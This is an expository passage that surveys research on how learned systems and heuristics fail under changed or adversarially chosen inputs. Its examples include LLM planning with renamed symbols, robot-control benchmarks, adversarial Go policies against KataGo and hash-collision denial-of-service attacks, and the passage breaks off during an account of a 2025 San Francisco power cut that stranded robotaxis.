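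In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) asked four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, for the mechanical advantage of pulley systems. A system with a mechanical advantage of 2 lets a person lift a weight with half the force. Systems with more pulleys usually have a higher advantage, so counting pulleys is a reasonable heuristic. To make this heuristic unreliable, the researchers added pulleys that only redirect the rope and leave the advantage unchanged. They also varied irrelevant details such as ceiling height, and presented each of the 810 diagrams five times.

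The models were right 23% to 26% of the time. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time for anyone who knew that the true advantage was always a whole number from 1 to 5. The number of pulleys best predicted the models' answers. For three of the four models, a higher true advantage did not raise the estimate after the researchers controlled for pulley count and other features. The models mostly ignored ceiling height and rope width, so they had apparently learned which parts of the diagram matter, but not how those parts work together.

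In a second study, the models had to say which of two systems had the greater advantage. One was real, and the other had the same number of pulleys scattered at random, so the models couldn't answer by counting pulleys. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.8. In a third study, the fake system was properly connected but transferred no force to the weight, and the score fell to 0.46, which the researchers interpreted as guessing.

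The models therefore did more than count pulleys, but they could not tell a working system from one that only looked functional. This may be partly because they received the diagrams as drawing code and had to work out from coordinates which ropes touched which pulleys. All four models are old, so these results are better evidence of how a heuristic fails than of how current systems perform.

### Planning without familiar names

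Planning problems allow a much cleaner comparison. A planner receives a list of actions, a starting state and a goal, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In a delivery problem, for example, the actions might be to load a package, drive between two connected cities and unload. A formal planning language defines each action precisely, and the names don't affect the definitions. If every "drive" becomes "xq7" and every "Paris" becomes "b9", the problem has the same solutions except for the new names.

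Researchers have used this change to test language models for several years, often with small problems. The block-stacking tasks in PlanBench, a common benchmark, have at most five blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 steps. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new, much harder tasks in each of eight planning domains, with up to 477 blocks and some plans longer than 1,000 steps. A separate program checked every plan.

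Their baselines were classical planners, which search through sequences of actions. LAMA is a common choice for such comparisons, and Scorpion Maidu won a section of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each had 30 minutes per task. These planners treat names as arbitrary labels, so replacing them with random strings makes no difference. Of the 360 tasks, each system solved:

| System | Original names | Random names | Change |
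|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 0% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

Random names used to make language models fail almost completely at planning. GPT-3.5 solved nothing under either condition. The failure caused by random names has nearly disappeared in Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, so the older results are outdated as proof that language models can't plan.

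The remaining 6% may be partly chance. After the renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more tasks in the Transport domain, and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more in Blocksworld. Random names can't make a problem easier, so differences of this size within a domain probably mean little. GPT-5 solved 53 fewer tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The classical planners show that renaming doesn't make the formal problem harder, but it removes help that a human planner would use. A person who reads "drive" knows that the truck will leave Paris, but would have to look up the definition of "xq7" each time. The drop therefore shows that models rely on the meaning of names, which is different from relying on a rule that gives wrong answers. A human baseline would show how much of the drop is specific to language models.

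Gemini 3.1 Pro's success probably did not come mainly from recognising familiar problems behind the random strings. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised the problem in four domains, for instance by identifying a grid with boxes to push as the game Sokoban, but never did in the other four. If recognition were the main reason, it should have lost many more tasks in the second group. It lost seven in each, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

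Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, still did poorly in some domains. In Rovers, which involves planning the work of exploration vehicles, it solved 16 of the 45 tasks with the original names, while LAMA solved 34. Gemini also used much more computing power than the classical planners, which run on a single processor core. Unlike a classical planner, a language model is not guaranteed to produce only valid plans, so Corrêa and colleagues needed the separate checker.

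Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so some of its failures may have been caused by reaching that limit. The same problem was central to a 2025 dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking", an Apple paper reporting that reasoning models fail on puzzles beyond a certain size. Critics objected that some puzzles required longer answers than the models could write, and that others had no solution.

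The first objection is easy to check for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, and if each move takes ten tokens to write, the answer is about five times as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro's output limit. A model could therefore know the correct procedure and still score zero. It could show that it knows the procedure by writing a short program, but that wouldn't test whether it can carry out every move without a mistake.

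Unsolvable puzzles are a worse flaw, because even a guaranteed algorithm would fail on them if the only accepted answer is a list of moves. In the planning study, each valid plan proves that its task had a solution. Some of those plans, including one with 1,729 steps from GPT-5, also show that long answers are possible in principle.

Progress may be less even than total scores suggest. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about parts of planning. Some questions were about single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what state it would lead to. Others were about the whole problem, such as whether a state can ever be reached. In the four-junction town, a single-step question would be which streets leave B, and a whole-problem question would be whether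 any route still leads to D.

The researchers then looked for the simplest statistical model that explained which questions each language model got right. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a model with two abilities, in which the chance of a right answer is

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1-b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2-b_2).$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the language model's abilities, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the question's difficulties, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Because the two terms multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability, which covers single steps, but hardly improved the second, which covers what is reachable.

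Huang and colleagues also had the models keep files of states still to explore, states already visited and dead ends, much like the frontier and settled set in Dijkstra's algorithm. Seven of the eight models that could use the files properly were no more accurate overall than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The format of a search algorithm evidently does not help a model that can't carry out the search reliably.

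These models were small, so the result may not apply to the strongest ones, and the questions test separate skills rather than complete plans. The result is still a reason to test for closures as well as new names, because closing a bridge can completely change which states are reachable, whereas renaming does not.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", into movements. Many research groups test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and success rates above 95% are common.

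These scores are less impressive than they look, because a robot could do well by memorising one movement for each scene. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only in very slight changes to where the objects start.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made seven kinds of change to these tasks. They moved the main camera, started the arm in a different pose, reworded the instruction, changed the lighting or background, added noise to the images, and rearranged the objects or added new ones. The benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks, according to *DIVA* (2026), and between 1,076 and 1,601 for each kind of change. Some of the success rates, in percent, were:

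| Model | Original | Camera | Arm pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |

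Moving the camera doesn't change the robot, the objects or the correct movements, so the drop is a perception failure. The version of OpenVLA-OFT with a second camera on the robot's wrist did much better, presumably because that camera still gave a familiar view. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's image with black, three models that also had a wrist camera succeeded in 43% to 67% of tasks. When every image was black, success fell almost to zero.

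The changes to the arm's starting pose are harder to classify. A new pose may make the task more difficult by requiring a longer or more awkward reach. But the model also has to act from positions its demonstrations never covered, as an imitation learner does after a mistake. Running a conventional motion planner from the same poses would show how much difficulty the change adds.

OpenVLA-OFT lost only 16 points when its instructions were reworded, but Fei and colleagues suspected that this was because the model made little use of the instructions at all. When they gave it blank instructions, its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks. It fell sharply only on the group with long tasks.

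The researchers then changed the requested object to another in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell nearly to zero, and the model tended to carry out the original task. In training, the model could usually work out the task from the scene alone, so doing the usual task for that scene worked as a shortcut. This shortcut also explains the high score on changes in wording, because changing an input doesn't affect a system that ignores it.

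*LIBERO-PRO* gives further evidence that some robots repeat memorised movements. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing, the model still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on empty air. When they put a can of soup there instead, it picked up the soup. When they gave it a meaningless string of letters as the instruction, it fetched the salad dressing as usual.

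In the test with the missing bottle, the robot's behaviour is more informative than its score, since nobody could fetch a bottle that isn't there. A robot with a perception problem might fumble or search in the wrong area, but a memorised movement would make it reach precisely for the bottle's old position.

Zhou and colleagues also moved objects by different distances. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, while π0.5, a stronger model, kept succeeding up to about 0.4 units. On one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts and the other two models in none. The researchers kept the altered tasks physically possible, but the changes may still have made them harder. Added difficulty might explain a moderate drop in success, but it would not explain why the robots kept reaching for the old position.

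These two benchmarks test different things. *APT* (2026) points out that *LIBERO-Plus* keeps the meaning of each task the same, so a good score there doesn't show that a robot can follow a new instruction. A robot that only replays its training movements fails under the position and task changes in *LIBERO-PRO*. *LIBERO-Plus* uses each altered task once, while a typical *LIBERO-PRO* score comes from 200 attempts, 20 at each of ten tasks, according to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026).

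Newer robot models do better on *LIBERO-Plus*, but the gains depend on what is changed. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares models trained only on the original tasks. Across all the altered tasks, OpenVLA scores 15.6%, OpenVLA-OFT 69.6% and the 2026 model LaST0 73.2%. With a moved camera, the paper's own method raises the success rate to 88.4%, from 80.2% for LaST0. With a new arm pose, LaST0 succeeds only 36.3% of the time, and the new method's gain of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance.

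*ΔWAM* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern. Its model succeeds in 96.2% of tasks with a new arm pose but in only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. The paper also reports an overall success rate of 87.8% on altered tasks, which doesn't fit these figures. With the usual number of tasks in each category, the overall rate could be at most 83.4%, even if the model never failed on noisy images. The category scores are more informative anyway, if they are correct.

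A good overall score can hide an almost complete failure under one kind of change. The robot model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranks fourth of fourteen overall and has the best score on noisy images, at 88.1%. When the camera moves, its success rate falls by 78.8 points, to 9.8%.

Moderate drops in overall performance are now more common than collapses. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one model fell from 96.75% on the original tasks to 80.03% on the altered ones without additional training. The paper warns that the categories differ in difficulty, so a larger drop in one doesn't prove that the model is weaker there.

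Training on the altered tasks also helps, but only partly. In *MemoryVLA++* (2026), it raised the success rate from 73.1% to 82.7%, which removed about a third of the failures. The two scores measure different things, because the changes were part of the training distribution for the second. That score therefore doesn't show how the robot would handle a change that nobody thought to include. Researchers keep adding such changes, and *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) is a newer benchmark that tests robustness across the whole process from perception to action.

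### Simpler games and different colours

Researchers can rule out added difficulty as the cause of a failure by making the altered task easier than the original. In 2025, Delfosse and colleagues took agents trained to play Atari video games and tested them on simplified versions of the games. The agents' scores dropped sharply, although human players had no such trouble.

In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent could learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball. An opponent that sometimes stands still is easier to beat, but watching its paddle no longer works. If the agent scores lower against this opponent, extra difficulty can't be the reason. The most natural explanation is that the agent relied on the paddle, although it could also have misperceived an unfamiliar screen.

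In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) altered the colour, size or shape of the objects in Push-T, a simulated task in which a blue agent pushes a grey T-shaped block to a target position. They measured how often three systems reached the goal.

Each system has a world model, a network that turns the current image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and is trained to predict how an action will change that list. To choose its actions, the system samples 300 possible sequences and uses the world model to predict where each would lead. It keeps the 30 sequences predicted to end closest to the goal, samples new ones around them, and repeats this for 30 rounds. It then carries out a 25-step plan without processing a new image. Each attempt lasts at most 50 steps, so the system has only one chance to correct a bad plan.

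The success rates, in percent, were:

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Agent colour | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Block colour | 22.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Background colour | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Agent size | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Agent shape | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
| Block shape | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Changing the agent's colour cut LeWM's success rate from about half to 12%, and changing the background colour cut it to 6%. The rates for altered versions are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 attempts per version. If so, chance can't explain LeWM's fall, but the difference between 12% for LeWM and 8% for PLDM is too small to interpret.

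LeWM's success rate had already fallen to 50.8% before the agent's colour was changed. It succeeds in 94% of attempts when the start and goal come from recordings of an expert, like those it trained on. For the colour test, Maes and colleagues took them from recordings of random actions, which kept the colours and physics the same but put the objects in less familiar positions. That change alone lowered LeWM's success rate by more percentage points than the new agent colour did afterwards.

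Every goal was a position that the recording reached 25 steps after the start, so every task was solvable. A new colour doesn't affect how the block moves, so the recoloured tasks are no harder for a correct method. Physical difficulty also doesn't explain PLDM's results. Its success rate fell to 8% with a new agent colour, which has no physical effect, but didn't fall with a new agent shape, which can affect how the agent pushes the block.

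The most likely cause is a shortcut in the system's perception. If the agent is blue in every training image, the network can find it by looking for the blue part, and nothing in training would discourage that rule. The search for a plan still works, but it starts from a wrong description of the scene, like a driver who runs Dijkstra's algorithm from the wrong corner.

Further tests with the background support this explanation. LeWM did well on backgrounds close to the original white and on green ones, but poorly on strong reds, blues and purples. The target in the original task is green, so the model had already encountered this colour. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) shows examples in which DINO-WM fails after a change in lighting or colour, while a version with a different visual representation reaches the same goal from the same start. The second version's success shows that the altered scenes were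 not too hard to solve.

DINO-WM had the smallest drop of the three systems when the agent's colour changed, losing only two points, but it had only 20 points to lose, so this is not a fair comparison of robustness. The cube-moving task in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) is a better test of DINO-WM, which stayed close to its usual success rate after every visual change. LeWM coped fairly well with new colours for the cube and the robot, but a new background or camera angle reduced its success rate to about 48%.

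LeWM's 48% success rate is what random actions achieve on that task, so it had lost nearly all its advantage over a system with no skill. Without the random baseline, a reader could easily have mistaken this for a moderate drop.

A new colour may worsen a model's predictions because of what the colour means or only because many pixels have changed. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) describes a way to separate these explanations. In 256 episodes, the experimenters recolour the block without moving any object, once in the agent's blue and once in a new orange chosen to change the image by almost exactly the same amount. If the model's predictions are worse for blue than for orange, the amount of change can't be the reason, and the model has probably been using blue to identify the agent.

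Maes and colleagues tested whether a system with a world model can detect when its predictions are unreliable by comparing them with what happens next. They used 256 attempts under each of four conditions, from familiar recordings to scenes with every feature altered. Prediction errors grew as the scenes became less familiar, but successful and failed attempts had largely the same range of errors, so a low error did not reliably indicate that the plan would work.

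## Searching for the inputs that break a heuristic

An adversary, which may be a person or a program, tries many inputs on a system and keeps the ones that make it fail. The researchers who recoloured blocks and moved cameras chose their changes without first checking which would do the most harm.

Test accuracy is a poor guide to how a system will do against an adversary, who can present even a very rare input every time. What matters now is whether the set $S$ of inputs open to the adversary contains a failing one,

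$$\text{is there an } x \in S \text{ for which } Q(x, f(x)) \text{ is false?}$$

and how much work it takes to find it.

Suppose a rule fails on one input in a billion. A tester who samples a million inputs has a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures, while an adversary who can work out the bad input from the rule can trigger the failure on the first try.

Defenders of learned systems usually start at a disadvantage, because an attacker needs only one undefended route. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness (proofs that small changes to an input can't alter a system's answer), describes years in which each new defence stopped one kind of attack and researchers then found another.

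### Keys that collide

The same problem affects ordinary software. A hash table stores items so that a program can find them quickly. A hash function turns each key, such as a name, into a number, and the number picks one of $b$ buckets. Keys in the same bucket form a list, which the program reads from the start. If the keys spread evenly over enough buckets, every list is short. A hash table always finds the right item. Only its speed is heuristic, because a fixed hash function does not guarantee that the keys will spread evenly.

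If all the keys land in one bucket, the program has to compare each new key with every earlier one. For $n$ keys this takes

$$0 + 1 + \dots + (n-1) = \frac{n(n-1)}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{2}$$

comparisons, or about 50 million for 10,000 keys. Scattered at random over 10,000 buckets, the same number of keys would need about 5,000.

The chance that $n$ random keys all land in the same bucket of a hash table with $b$ buckets is $(1/b)^{n-1}$, which is already $10^{-27}$ for ten keys and a thousand buckets. But Crosby and Wallach (2003) showed in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* that an attacker can easily make this happen if they know the hash function, control the keys, and can get enough of them into the table.

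One of their targets was the programming language Perl. In half an hour, an old desktop processor found 46 eight-letter strings that leave the hash function of one Perl version in its starting state. Joining any three of these strings, in any order, gives a 24-letter string that also leaves the function in that state. The 46 strings therefore yield $46^3$, or 97,336, colliding keys with no further searching.

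Inserting about 90,000 of these keys took 6,506 seconds. Keys built to attack a different version of Perl went into the same table in under two seconds, so collisions caused the delay, not the strange-looking strings. Crosby and Wallach also attacked Bro, a program that monitors a network for intruders. They made it miss 71% of incoming packets using less traffic than a dial-up modem could carry. The Squid web cache took only 38% longer to process the hostile requests.

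They recommend universal hashing as the remedy. When the program starts, it picks a hash function at random from a family in which any two keys have only a small chance $\varepsilon$ of colliding. With $\varepsilon$ at one in 10,000, any 10,000 keys need at most about 5,000 comparisons on average, even if an attacker chose them. As in the randomised estimate of tour length, the probability comes from the program's own choice, so a hostile input can't change it as long as the attacker doesn't know which function the program picked. On data too large for the processor's fast memory, a universal hash function was moderately slower than the crudest function they tested, processing 33 megabytes a second compared with 50.

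### A weak player that beats KataGo

An attacker can read a hash function and calculate which keys collide. Nobody can find a trained network's weaknesses this way, so researchers have trained other networks to find them.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

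*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, made only legal moves, and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the parameters.

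The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. A hand-written rule about when to pass completely stopped this attack. The researchers then trained a second attacker against the patched program. It won 97% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training this second attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

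The attacker is so weak at Go that amateurs beat it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it beats KataGo by building a small group, letting KataGo surround that group with a ring of stones, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

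KataGo's developer suggested that the weakness came from its convolutional network. Such a network combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer, so it might have learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe that fails on larger groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top humans at 65,536 visits, but at that setting it still lost 78% of games to a version of the ring attack, so convolution can't be the whole explanation.

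The more likely cause is self-play. Rings seldom arise when a program plays itself, so it has few examples to learn from. Self-play can also produce misleading results. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares self-play games with an oracle, a program that gives the true result of every position. It counts positions in which the player to move should lose but goes on to win because the opponent makes a mistake. The network then trains on a lost position as if it were a good one. When both players are copies of the same network, they share its blind spots and may rarely exploit them.

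Full-size Go has no oracle, but exact search can settle some local fights. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems about whether a group can survive, all solved by a program that automatically identifies which part of the board matters. Researchers can check a learned program's evaluations against proved answers like these.

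### Retraining against the attack

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker about 50% more, and it began to win with a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues went on to attack later networks. They also ran nine rounds of training of their own, in each of which a copy of KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new copy. One figure in the results below, for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

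| KataGo network | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, retrained | Adapted ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, retrained | Adapted ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, retrained | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023, retrained | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, retrained | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
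| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table can't show whether KataGo's defences improved from one year to the next, but it does show that every defended network still lost many games to some attacker. The defences helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, the new attacker almost stopped winning when KataGo searched more, whereas the original attack had worked well even against deep searches.

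In the gift attack, which involves no ring, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason, as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The network makes this mistake even though its input marks such moves as illegal. Because the rule hardly ever affects the best move, a network that fails to learn it is hardly penalized in training.

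The rings differ in size and in what lies inside them. Humans find them similar and equally easy to defend against, but a network that has learned to handle one kind can still fail on another. The retraining examples evidently weren't enough for the network to learn a general rule about rings, just as a driver's past trips aren't enough to work out the right turn at a new junction.

It is also risky to conclude that a system is safe because an attack on it failed. In the nine-round experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against the versions they had trained on. It could easily have looked as if the defence had improved, but the ninth attacker then beat all those versions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

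Retraining has had similar results outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Retraining cut the number of successful attacks at the network's weakest point from 36,610 to 1,339, but lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs from about 96% to 94.5%. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

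### Small edits with known answers

People have to judge whether a photograph altered by an attacker still shows the same thing, but in a mathematical problem one can sometimes prove what an edit does to the answer. In 2021, Geisler and colleagues used edits with provable effects to attack neural networks trained on two hard problems, satisfiability and the traveling salesman problem.

In a satisfiability problem, the task is to decide whether some choice of values for true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list, such as "a or b" and "not a or c". Adding a condition to a problem that has no solution can't create one, and removing a condition from a problem that has a solution leaves that solution valid. An attacker who knows whether a problem has a solution can therefore make the corresponding change without solving the problem again.

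For the traveling salesman problem, an attacker who knows the best tour can add a city $Z$ and still know the best tour, if $Z$ is in the right place. Visiting $Z$ between cities $A$ and $B$ adds

$$d(A,Z) + d(Z,B) - d(A,B)$$

to a tour, where $d$ is distance. Removing $Z$ from any tour of the larger map leaves a tour of the old map, which can't be shorter than the old best. So the new best tour is at least as long as the old one plus the smallest detour to $Z$ between any pair of cities. If the pair with the smallest detour are neighbours on the old best tour, inserting $Z$ between them achieves this minimum. A city placed exactly on one leg of the tour is the simplest case, because it adds no distance at all.

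Geisler and colleagues searched for edits of this kind that would change a network's answer from right to wrong, and found that the networks they tested were not robust to small edits. The true answers were known, so the errors could not be blamed on ambiguity in the edited problems. An edit can make a problem harder, but an exact solver would still answer it correctly given enough time.

Learned database indexes have a weakness closer to that of hash tables. An index uses a record's key to find its position in a sorted list. A learned index fits a formula to the keys, uses it to predict the position, and then searches nearby. If 1,000 keys are evenly spaced, a straight line predicts every position exactly. Suppose an attacker adds 100 keys, crowded together in the middle of the range. Every key above them moves up 100 places, and no straight line fits them all exactly. The least-squares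 line is wrong by about 20 places on average and by about 50 near the middle. In 2020, Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia showed how to choose added keys that increase the prediction error of learned indexes.

The loss of speed in this example is limited. Repeated halving can search 50 places on either side in about seven comparisons, compared with about eleven for the whole list. The attacker has removed much of the learned index's advantage, but the slowdown is far smaller than the one in Perl's hash table, which became thousands of times slower.

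### Chosen changes and chance changes

Searching for failing inputs can show that they exist, but not how often they occur in ordinary use. KataGo lost 97% of its games to an opponent trained to beat it, but that figure doesn't measure how well it plays against other opponents. Go players had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

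Other bad inputs are common. Crosby and Wallach also discuss unbalanced binary trees, which store each new key to the left of larger keys and to the right of smaller ones. If the keys arrive in sorted order, each key goes below the previous one and the tree turns into a list. Storing 10,000 keys then takes about 50 million comparisons, compared with about 156,000 on average in random order. Customer numbers and dates often arrive already sorted, so this can happen without an attacker. The hash table and the tree have the same worst case, and a programmer can judge which one is likely to reach it only by knowing about the incoming data.

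The simplex method is a standard way to find the best use of limited resources, such as how many loaves and cakes a bakery should make with its flour and oven time. The possible plans form a shape with flat sides, and the method moves from corner to corner, improving the plan as it goes. It is usually fast, but in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed a distorted cube on which a common version of the method visits every corner. A cube in $d$ dimensions has $2^d$ corners, so with 50 variables the method would take about $10^{15}$ steps.

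Spielman and Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 to explain why such cases cause so little trouble in practice. An opponent picks the worst possible problem $x$, and then chance adds a small amount of noise $g$, scaled by $\sigma$, to its numbers. If $T$ is the running time, the quantity of interest is

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_g\bigl[T(x + \sigma g)\bigr],$$

the expected time on the worst problem after the noise. For one version of the simplex method, they proved that this grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and of $1/\sigma$, so slight noise removes the exponential worst case in expectation.

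The version they analysed follows the outline of the shape's two-dimensional shadow. The turns at the corners of this outline add up to 360 degrees, so if it has a huge number of corners, most of the turns must be tiny. Random noise makes it unlikely that many turns are that small.

An opponent can make a learned solver fail by adding one well-placed city, while random noise of a similar size can make the simplex method run quickly on a problem that an opponent designed to slow it down. Smoothed analysis assumes that the noise is added after the opponent has chosen the problem. An opponent who could see the noise and then adjust the numbers might restore the bad case. The theorem covers only the running time of the simplex method, so it gives no reason to expect random noise to make a learned solver more accurate.

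### Hard instances in the design of heuristics

Designers can also use adversarial search before deploying a heuristic. In automated heuristic design, a language model writes many short programs for a task, a computer scores them on sample problems, and the model combines and edits the best ones. The samples serve as a training distribution, so the winning program may contain shortcuts that work only on those samples.

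In *RAISE*, Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) studied this using online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and a program must put each into a bin before seeing the next. BestFit, a classical rule, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. Dósa and Sgall proved in 2014 that BestFit never uses more than 1.7 times the smallest possible number of bins, so it counts as an approximation algorithm. Programs designed by language models have no such bound.

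Liu and colleagues measured waste, the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. In tests with 5,000 items whose sizes followed five new distributions, BestFit averaged 1.95%. A program from EoH, a design method that is newer than BestFit but predates their work, averaged 4.78%, more than twice as much.

Their own method, RAISE, looks for the heuristic

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; \min_{s' \in B_\varepsilon} \text{score}(h, s'),$$

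where $B_\varepsilon$ contains every problem within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of the samples. After every five rounds of design, a separate search finds a nearby problem on which the current best heuristic does badly and adds it to the samples. In practice the method averages the scores instead of taking the minimum, which made the selection unstable, and it has no proof of convergence.

Waste averaged 3.60% without the search for hard problems and 1.95% with it, across 60 sets of test problems. The gain is large but depends on $\varepsilon$. In the tests with 5,000 items, RAISE averaged 1.67% with the best setting and 2.86% with another, which is worse than BestFit. BestFit also beat RAISE in three of the four settings with only 1,000 items.

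The abstract's claim that earlier methods degrade by up to 19 times when the distribution changes is based on a comparison of two methods on one distribution, where EoH wasted 5.30% and RAISE wasted 0.27%. BestFit wasted 0.30% on the same problems. In job scheduling, RAISE beat the best rival method by less than 1%, and in vehicle routing it sometimes did slightly worse.

Searching for hard problems can also make heuristics worse. When Liu and colleagues removed the step that pulls each new problem back towards the samples, waste rose to 5.96%, more than with no search. They suggest that the heuristics adapted to extreme problems and became worse on typical ones. However, another variant without the distance limit averaged 2.01% waste, so this explanation seems incomplete.

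*MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) develops heuristics and problems together. It compares two heuristics at a time and searches for problems on which one beats the other by as much as possible. It then keeps different heuristics for different kinds of problem. The researchers tested it on traveling salesman problems with 200 cities, four times as many as in training. Using the best of three selected heuristics for each problem, it produced tours that were on average 12.2% longer than the optimum, compared with 15.2% for the best rival method under the same best-of-three rule.

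The new problems accounted for only a small part of this success. In separate tests, keeping the original problems fixed raised the average excess length from 9.57% to 10.24%, a relative increase of 7%. Replacing the map of specialists with a single pool of heuristics raised it to 13.12%. In *RAISE*, removing the search for hard problems increased waste by 85%. The two methods differ in their tasks and starting samples, and MOSAIC's specialists may already provide some of the variety that RAISE gets only from its search.

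## What happened when deployed systems met changed conditions

Learned systems in everyday use face changes that no experimenter chose, and there is usually no unchanged setting to compare with, so it is harder to find out why a system failed. A heuristic may appear to fail because staff are overloaded, the data are out of date, or the scoring method favours another kind of system.

### A power cut in San Francisco

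On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

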